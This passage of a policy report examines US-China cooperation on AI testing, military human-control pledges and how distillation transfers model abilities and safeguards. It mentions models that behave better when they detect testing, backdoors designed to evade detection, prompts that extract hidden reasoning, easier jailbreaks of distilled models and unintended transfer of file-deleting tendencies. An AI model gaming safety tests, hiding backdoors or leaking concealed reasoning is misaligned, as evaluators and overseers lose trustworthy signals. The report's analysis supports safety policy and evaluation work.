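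The Shanghai AI Laboratory works on the dangers that concern the US government. It published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend work on it or withdraw it.

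In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory then applied the framework to recent Chinese and American models. The tests covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

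These results are old. A model like GLM-5.3 would probably do much worse on the cyber tests. The laboratory issued a revised version with harder cyber scenarios in February 2026. The laboratory also builds models, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

CAISI's reports mostly measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones, while the Shanghai framework measures how close any model is to a danger threshold. The Shanghai approach is easier to use in a joint exercise because neither side has to start by accepting that it is behind.

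### Why a good test can teach what it measures

ExploitBench tests how well a model can attack software, but it could also be used to train a model to do so. It gives the model a flawed version of the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, along with the fix. The model's task is to build the most powerful attack it can. A scoring program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the target. A developer could let a model try thousands of times and reinforce whatever scores more points. The partial credit makes the test more useful for training, since even a weak model gets some reward for the first steps.

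ExploitBench is public, so sharing it would change nothing. CAISI keeps its biology questions private. Even without the answers, a list of the questions that worry government experts would show a weapons builder which steps are difficult.

Keeping test questions secret also makes the scores more reliable. Public questions end up in training data, and a model may then repeat memorized answers instead of solving the problems. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public software test and 19 points behind on the private one. The two tests measure different skills, so memorization may explain only part of the wider gap or none of it, but the risk still gives CAISI a reason not to share PortBench with anyone who trains models.

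Tests for backdoors are the least suitable for sharing. In its joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If the United States shared its methods for finding such differences, anyone who wanted to hide a backdoor would know which methods to evade.

### What rivals can share safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether each kind of joint research would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opening to harm the other. It identifies shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems as the most suitable areas for cooperation. Protocols correspond to definitions and procedures in the list of things to exchange. The same three risks weigh heavily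 against sharing test questions in biology or giving a rival access to an unreleased model.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which researchers from several countries including the United States and China helped write, takes a slightly more favorable view. It includes some evaluations in the research that it says would serve everyone without giving anybody much of a competitive advantage. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because "evaluation" covers both tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown order and tests of whether it can design a pathogen, and the first kind is far safer to share.

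The most promising subject for exchange is probably how models behave when they realise they are being tested. A model may then behave better than it would in real use, so the test result is worth little. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. At the Brookings discussion in October, Matt Sheehan listed this problem among useful subjects for technical exchange, along with tests for loss of control and the design of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which testers run risky models. Both countries need answers to these problems, and a better sandbox is hard to turn into a weapon. Sheehan thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to limits, China Daily reported.

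Scientists from China and the West have already agreed on some things to test for. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who sign joint statements. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. Under the proposal, developers would have to show through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross these lines.

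In Shanghai in July 2025, the group recommended more detailed procedures. It called for internal checks, outside evaluations and simulated attacks before a developer releases a powerful model. It also said that if a model can help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, the developer should explain the risk to its government.

These statements give negotiators a list of subjects that respected people in both countries have endorsed, but they do not define what counts as passing a test. For example, Kimi K3 took over an undefended simulated network once in ten attempts, and the Beijing statement does not specify whether that crosses its line on cyberattacks. Someone would have to decide how many successes would cross it, against what defences and at what cost per attempt.

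### A first exchange

CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could start by testing the same two open-weight models, one from each country. They would agree on a public test and a written procedure, each run the test at home, then compare scores and find out why any differed. Each would learn how far to trust the other's scores without either side revealing private test questions or unreleased models. The trade officials who run the dialogue would only have to approve the plan and receive the results.

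Beijing might well object that this leaves out the most powerful American models, which are closed. CAISI can test any open-weight Chinese model without asking permission, while Chinese testers depend on what American companies allow. The objection is fair, but granting access would be a bad first step, because an account that lets testers question a model at length could also be used to distill it. American companies could instead run an agreed public test themselves and report the scores, though the Chinese side would have to trust that the scores were accurate.

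Software may eventually offer a better method, in which a tester puts private questions to a private model and receives only the score. The non-profit OpenMined develops tools that could make this possible by letting one party run calculations on another's data without seeing it. According to NIST, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined. Before using such tools, two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on whose computers to run them on.

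The two countries could compare procedures without waiting for any of this. NIST's draft on measuring uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, and Chinese laboratories could submit criticisms without a summit.

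## Keeping humans in charge of military decisions

CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory test models that companies build, but armed forces decide how to use AI in war. The two governments have one statement on military AI that both published, in November 2024, and one agreement that only an American official has described, in November 2026. The 2024 statement covers much less but is firmer.

### The Lima statement

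Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed" that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The formal Chinese readout, reprinted with the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has the same sentence but uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". A fuller Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), uses "affirmed". Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

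According to the White House and the fuller Chinese account, both presidents also called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The formal Chinese readout omits this, so Beijing seems to have given it less weight than the nuclear point.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, although both governments included it in their remarks on AI. The headline of Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) therefore goes further than the text. The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system could still watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real and rank a president's options. If a president with ten minutes to decide accepts the first option on the screen, a human has made the decision, even though the software's analysis largely determined it.

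The Lima statement was political, so it does not legally bind Biden's successor. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also cancelled Biden's main directive on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". Biden's guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence law in December 2024, so the cancellation probably does not mean that Washington now wants AI to replace humans in those steps. But a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask the Trump administration to repeat the Lima sentence in its own name.

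### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

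The first version covers every military decision, even a drone firing at a single truck. The other two cover only "major" actions or operations, and Bessent did not explain what counts as "major". The last is the weakest because it applies only to launching an operation. Once a commander has ordered one, AI systems could choose every target without breaking the promise.

Xinhua's readout includes Xi's general sentence about keeping AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed the military point, and the White House does not seem to have published a text of it. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

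Xi may well have agreed in conversation. His sentence about human control is broad enough to include weapons, and Bessent may have inferred the military part himself. But after Lima, the Chinese foreign ministry published the point about nuclear weapons within a day, so its silence this time is some evidence that Beijing did not consider the matter settled. Bessent also runs the Treasury, which has no authority over what the Pentagon builds.

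### What "human control" can mean

A person can control a weapon by approving each target, by watching the weapon and stopping it if necessary, or by setting limits before releasing it. Each reading permits everything the stricter ones do, and more:

| What the person does | Weapons it permits | Weapons it still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each target | Remotely piloted drones; homing missiles that an operator has aimed at a chosen target | Ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles |
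| Watches, and can stop the weapon | Those guns, and air defence batteries in automatic mode | Drones that go on choosing targets after losing contact with their operator |
| Sets the area, time and type of target in advance | Those drones, and munitions that circle over an area and dive on any enemy radar they detect | Weapons released without any such limits |

The Pentagon distinguishes these weapons by the operator's role, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and the category includes some missiles that guide themselves after launch. An "operator-supervised" weapon selects and attacks targets on its own, but a person can override it. Other governments can define these terms differently. The Congressional Research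 Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

Most people probably have the first reading in mind when they hear "human control", but armies find it hard to apply. A missile skimming the sea may give a ship's crew only seconds to respond, so navies have let defensive guns fire automatically for decades. Over land, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how drones in Ukraine crash or drift away when jamming cuts them off from their operators. A single small attack drone can also occupy three to six people. A drone that needs no permission to strike would solve both the jamming and staffing problems, and drones already carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of that war.

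Even under the strictest reading, human approval can become a formality if software chooses the targets. Suppose a program combines images from hundreds of drones and proposes 200 targets in an hour, and one officer has to approve them. The officer would have 18 seconds for each target and would approve many strikes without being able to check them. CSIS argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator, because the decision to kill happens in the software, not in the drone.

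CSIS finds that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy, but the same paper describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. If specialists can use "autonomous" inconsistently within one paper, the United States and China, which distrust each other, will need to define autonomy before they promise anything about it.

### What the United States has declared

American policy rests on the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon, and may be very low for a ship's gun. An official said when the directive was released that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. It does require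 testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities. That is a large gap if Washington means Bessent's first version literally, because "any military decisions" would include the decision to use an AI agent to attack a power grid.

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. The memorandum's public text does not require a person to approve each strike. It calls for "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which fits supervising a system better than approving each strike. The memorandum also accuses unnamed competitors, most likely including China, of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Less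 than six months later, Bessent described an agreement with China on such oversight.

Congress may make the existing standard harder to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence law would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, keeping the vague word "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

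Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a memo of 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview, the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The mission statement describes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and does not mention human control (quoted in Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). CSIS reports that the Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare started with $225 million in late 2025, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

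None of this contradicts the Shenzhen agreement as Bessent described it. Many unmanned weapons have a human pilot, and a general could order a "major operation" by thousands of drones that then find their own targets. If the promise only requires a human to order each major operation, the Pentagon could keep it without changing its plans.

### What China has declared

China has not published a comparable directive for its forces. It has set out its position mainly in papers and statements at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

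In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five conditions: it is lethal, operates without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed its makers' expectations. A drone that hunts people on its own but can be switched off would not count as unacceptable. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China can support a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build.

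The two countries' documents are closest on supervision. The Chinese paper opposes weapons that nobody can stop, and Trump's memorandum calls for systems that somebody can correct. A sentence requiring that a person always be able to halt an autonomous weapon would fit both governments' declared policies better than one requiring approval of each target. It would also have a practical effect, because it would rule out drones that keep operating after losing contact.

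### Votes and conferences

Both governments have been more willing to endorse general principles than rules. Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted the REAIM conferences on responsible military AI, which end with nonbinding declarations. The UN General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons.

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
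| First General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The American position has changed more than the Chinese one. Under Biden, Washington backed the declarations and promoted one of its own. Under Trump, it has opposed or avoided them, in keeping with his general dislike of global rules. China has kept its options open throughout. Other countries want more. In September 2025, 42 states, not including the United States or China, called for "meaningful human control" at the Geneva talks, according to The Cove, an Australian army website.

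An agreement that humans must take part in any military decision involving AI would thus go further than anything either government has agreed to with anyone else, which is a reason to doubt the broadest version of Bessent's account. But Trump's team prefers bilateral deals, and China might make a promise to the United States that it would not make to 190 countries.

### What an uncheckable promise is worth

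From the outside, a drone that needs human permission to strike looks the same as one that doesn't. The difference may be a software setting that a technician can change overnight. The wreckage after a strike is unlikely to show whether an officer approved the target. Military manuals and exercises offer some clues, but an army might not follow them in combat.

Governments have made promises of this kind before. In June 1998 President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would no longer aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither country could check that the other had complied, and American crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The announcement improved the mood but required almost nothing of either country. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent because it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union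 joined it while secretly building an enormous germ weapons programme, which Russia's president admitted only in 1992. The United States had given up its own programme before the convention existed.

Sceptics of a promise on military AI can point to that second case. The side that keeps the promise accepts slower weapons that jamming can disable, while the other side can cheat with little risk of discovery. A government that fears this will prepare to cheat too. The public may believe the two countries have dealt with the danger.

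Supporters can answer that governments will mostly keep some promises out of self-interest. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and the Chinese Communist Party, which has insisted since Mao that it must command the army, is very unlikely to hand that command to software. A public promise also helps people inside each government, such as a military lawyer who objects to a new weapon and can now cite the president. And it gives the two armed forces a reason to explain to each other what they mean by control, which they have not done in public.

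The promise is less useful the more a country would gain by breaking it. The gain is small for nuclear weapons, so the Lima sentence is useful even without inspections. It is also small for starting a major conventional operation, which takes orders from many people anyway. The gain is large for single strikes by cheap drones under heavy jamming, and a promise that nobody can check would probably be broken within the first weeks of a war. Bessent's narrowest version is therefore the most believable, though it would change the least.

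A promise of human control can even make an accident more dangerous if the other side believes it. Suppose an American drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and sinks a Chinese patrol boat. If Beijing trusts that a human approves every American attack, it will conclude that an American officer ordered this one. Washington would have to convince Beijing quickly that the American safeguard had failed. The two militaries should therefore put their planned arrangement on crisis communication in place before any broad promise about human control, or at least at the same time.

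## How distillation works and what it can transfer

The importance of the American accusations of distillation depends on how much of its ability a model can pass to another through its answers. Some abilities transfer easily and others hardly at all. The amount transferred also depends on whether the copying company can see the model's reasoning or only its final answers.

### The original method

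Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) as a way to make small, cheap models out of large ones. Engineers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

A model that recognises images or predicts the next word first gives every possible answer a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

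p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score, or logit, of answer i, and p_i is the probability of that answer. The function exp is the exponential, and the sum Σ_j runs over all possible answers j, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose a model completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" a score of 5, "Sydney" 2 and "Toronto" 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 3, they are 64%, 24% and 12%. The right answer alone would teach a student model nothing about Sydney and Toronto, but the probabilities show that Sydney is the more natural mistake. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) explains that the relative sizes of even very small probabilities contain a good deal of knowledge, and that a higher temperature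 makes those differences easier to learn from.

During training, the student produces its own probabilities, q_i, at the same high temperature. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce −Σ_i p_i log q_i, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

### What an outsider can copy

Customers of a closed model usually see only text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not reveal their logits. An outsider therefore collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise:

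L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer, and θ stands for the student's parameters. The term p_θ(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer, and the sum runs over all the collected pairs. The student predicts each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a long answer gives it more to learn from than a short one. *SODA* (2026) calls this method the dominant approach when a developer has only the teacher's text.

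The outsider in the Australian example sees "Canberra" but doesn't see that "Sydney" was the second most likely answer. It could ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, but it would have to pay for every answer just to learn about one word.

Text is also limited because it shows only the path the teacher took. If the student makes a mistake halfway through a task, its training data may not cover the situation that follows. A developer that can run the teacher model directly can address this by having it score the student's own attempts token by token. An outsider needs a substitute, such as prompting the teacher to grade the student's work.

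*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four uses of a teacher: grading, writing new training data, revealing chains of reasoning, and cleaning data that the developer already has. A company that uses an American model only to remove errors from its own data may copy none of the model's text into the student.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, prefers the term "synthetic data" for most of this. In the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he points out that the 2015 technique can't be used through an ordinary commercial service, because customers never get the probabilities it requires. But governments and companies now use "distillation" for both that technique and training on synthetic data.

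### Why reasoning and transcripts are worth more

A student model trained only on the teacher's final answers, such as "42", has to infer how the teacher reached them. If the training data also includes the teacher's working, the student can learn the method and use it on other problems.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training on answers alone with training on a teacher model's reasoning, using a small Llama model of about 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning from commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, it scored between 52% and 55%. The starting score is suspiciously low for such easy problems, so part of the gain probably came from learning to write answers in the format the test requires. On MATH, a harder set, the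 model scored 11% after training on answers alone and only 16% after training on the best teacher's reasoning.

American developers now often hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. In the same experiments, training on summaries still helped, though less than training on full reasoning, so hiding the reasoning weakens distillation but doesn't prevent it. CNAS also notes that carefully written prompts can sometimes make a model output the hidden text. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that this reasoning is what Chinese researchers most want to obtain, because it is the most expensive ability to build.

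Agent transcripts are valuable for a similar reason. When an AI agent repairs a program, the transcript records which files it opened, which commands it tried, what went wrong and how it recovered. A customer sees most of this because the work takes place on the customer's computer. Even if the provider hides the agent's reasoning, the agent's actions show much of its method.

A weak student may need such transcripts to get started. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) considers letting a student learn from its own successes on realistic web tasks, but a model with 4 billion parameters is rarely competent enough for that. The researchers therefore kept a frontier model as the teacher and kept its transcripts close to the student's style, since a student has more difficulty learning from text unlike its own.

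### The same technique with and without permission

Training a student on a teacher's answers involves much the same engineering whoever owns the teacher. What differs is permission, and usually how much the student's developer can see:

| Teacher | What the student's developer sees | Permission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own model | Everything, including probabilities | Not needed | Google makes its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models |
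| Another developer's open-weight model | Everything, because it can run the model itself | Depends on the licence | DeepSeek lets others distil its R1 model |
| Another developer's closed model | Usually text only | Terms of service usually forbid it for competing products | The alleged copying of Anthropic's Claude |

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew a similar distinction in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), describing the last case as a breach of contract. Academics also distil closed models for research, and the industry mostly considers this legitimate if they do not build a competing product. Some providers even support distillation, as OpenAI does by offering business customers tools to distil its models.

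Open-weight models complicate the distinction. If one company distils Claude against Anthropic's terms and publishes the resulting model, a second company can distil that model under its licence. The second company hasn't broken any promise to Anthropic, but it may still gain some of Claude's abilities.

### Working out the scale

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion. A large model's pretraining set, the text it first learns from, may contain 15 trillion tokens. *AraReasoner* (2025), a study of Arabic language tasks, gives 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. The exchanges would amount to about 0.2% of such a set.

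By another measure, 16 million exchanges are a lot. They are 20 times the roughly 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The difference in tokens is smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the average R1 sample at around 5,000 tokens, for a total of about 4 billion. At 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would contain 32 billion, or eight times as many.

The assumed length of each exchange matters a great deal. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, because much of the alleged activity involved long coding and agent tasks. The number of alleged exchanges has also grown. By October it was at least 44.8 million from four companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American think tank. SCSP stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

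| Tokens per exchange | Total for 16 million exchanges | Share of 15 trillion | Total for 44.8 million exchanges | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2% | 90 billion | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.1% | 448 billion | 3.0% |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 2.7% | 1,120 billion | 7.5% |

The higher figures probably overstate how much new text the companies received. In a long agent session, the customer's software usually resends the earlier conversation with each request, so a simple count includes the same words many times.

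Even the highest total could not replace pretraining, for which a company still has to gather trillions of tokens and pay for the computing power to train on them. But distilled text is useful mainly in post-training, when a developer turns a model that predicts text into one that solves problems. Post-training sets are far smaller. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of example answers for Olmo 3, an open model, and he thinks a set ten times as large would be reasonable. Under any assumption in the table, the alleged exchanges would provide enough text for a serious post-training effort.

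The exchanges were also split unevenly among the three companies. CNAS argues that the exchanges would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the companies. But the smallest campaign had only about 150,000 exchanges, which is less than 4 billion tokens even on Lambert's highest assumption, while CNAS itself puts R1's set at 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert expected that campaign to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

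### Early experiments

The best-known early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that models trained on ChatGPT's output learned its confident style but not its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed little or no improvement, and some scores fell.

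Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, and the student came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. They concluded that broad imitation would need either an enormous amount of data or a better base model, meaning a model that has completed pretraining but little other training.

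Leading Chinese developers now have much better base models. If the allegations are right, some also have far more data, since 32 billion tokens is over 200 times the most Gudibande and colleagues used. Their result is therefore a poor guide to what a well-equipped company can do in 2026, but their warning about style still applies to any ranking based on people's preferences.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested a different way to gain ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek had its model attempt each question 16 times and compared the attempts:

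A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages it. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, each correct attempt gets an A_i of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

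Using this method alone, DeepSeek raised its model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. No teacher's reasoning was necessary at that stage. For smaller models, however, learning from R1's answers worked better than reinforcement learning applied directly, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports. Epoch AI compared R1 with students that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen models:

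| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students kept most of R1's skill at ordinary mathematics, even at a fraction of its size. They lost more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that require factual knowledge as well as reasoning. The model cards cited in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describe fine-tuning the students on samples of R1's output, though Epoch AI describes them as having learned from R1's probabilities. An outsider could also fine-tune on samples from a closed model that showed its reasoning.

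### Newer experiments

Mathematical ability still transfers more easily than scientific ability in newer work. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a text-only teacher for a Qwen student with 4 billion parameters. The student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 24% to 65%, but its GPQA score rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%. The student started with its own reasoning mode switched off, so some of the mathematical gain may reflect ability it already had.

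In the same experiment, an older method raised the AIME score only to 27.5%. That method, described in *SODA*, trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student for answers that look like the teacher's. Two companies with identical sets of Claude's answers could therefore get very different results by using different methods. Lambert also reports many cases in which a strong teacher's answers unexpectedly made a student worse.

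*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied long agent tasks. The student model could consult a stronger, closed adviser model during training but took the final tests alone. Its success rate was 59.8% when the training scored its own attempts using what it had learned from the adviser, 55.4% when it imitated the responses it had produced with help, and 52.1% when it learned only from successes it had achieved without help. Access to the adviser therefore raised the success rate by up to 7.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points from imitation alone.

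### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Epoch AI made the most useful estimate in April 2026 by comparing publicly known distilled models, though it did not directly measure any Chinese company's gains. It guessed that distillation could reduce the computing power needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and by more for narrow skills. It doubted that this could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power could perform as if it had two fifths.

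*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mostly give a model a start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. American companies also buy worked solutions from human experts, and Chinese companies could do the same at home if they lost access to American models. Zyphra distils other models too, so it has some interest in defending the practice.

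CNAS doubts that China could replace the data so easily, because China's industry for expert-written data and training exercises is less developed. It also argues that competitive companies would not run such large campaigns unless they expected some benefit. That benefit need not be decisive, because the campaigns cost little compared with training a model. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost about $480,000, while CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

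The sceptical case is strongest for mathematics, where DeepSeek's model learned much by trial and error. It is weaker for agent tasks that take hours. A model that fails all its attempts gets no useful signal from reinforcement learning, but training on a few successful transcripts from a stronger model can get it to succeed sometimes. Distillation probably matters most when a Chinese company is trying to add an ability that its own model barely has.

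Leaderboard rankings cannot show how much distillation matters. The Information reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken the leading American models on Arena's coding leaderboard. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said this challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distillation. But a student model can surpass its teacher on some tasks, especially if it has several teachers and further training of its own. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because the company had distilled Opus into it well.

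Measuring distillation's effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the experiment would be extremely expensive. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. More recently, tilmanr and Schaeffer called its influence plausibly significant in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026). Both views can be right, and together with Epoch AI's estimate they suggest that cutting off access would slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

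### Whether safeguards survive

American companies protect their models mainly by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters that check inputs and outputs. The filters stay on the company's servers, so distillation cannot transfer them to a student model.

A student model can learn to refuse requests only if its training data includes refusals. A company that asks Claude for programming help will mostly collect code, and it has good reason to discard any refusals as useless. The student may then become better at writing software, including harmful software, without learning when Claude would have declined.

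The developer of a distilled model has to add safeguards separately. For R1, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a model that rewarded safe behaviour. CAISI found that DeepSeek models were much easier to jailbreak than American ones. That could equally be because safeguards were lost in distillation or because DeepSeek distilled nothing and spent less effort on safety.

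Distillation can transfer unsafe behavior even when nobody intends it to. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied teacher models biased towards actions such as deleting files. The transfer is called "subliminal" because the student model picks up a trait from examples that do not openly show it. In one set of tests, students with 8 billion parameters chose deletion 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% without the biased teaching. The effect was smaller but still clear at 32 billion parameters, at 22.8% compared with 6.6%. Results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% for the smaller students, so a developer could not predict the outcome from the data alone.

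Better distillation techniques may make this problem more common. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) warns that they can transfer a closed model's undesirable behaviour to cheaper models that are easier to deploy, and recommends stronger safety tests alongside them. Those tests have to cover the finished student, because it may not refuse the requests its teacher refuses.

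## How to judge the allegations against Chinese companies

American companies and agencies have accused eight Chinese AI developers of distilling American models without permission. Three US agencies named six of them on 8 September 2026, and Anthropic named two more that week. Each accusation combines several claims, and the evidence gets weaker from one question to the next:

1. Did the traffic occur?
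2. Who sent it?
3. Did the sender train a model on the answers?
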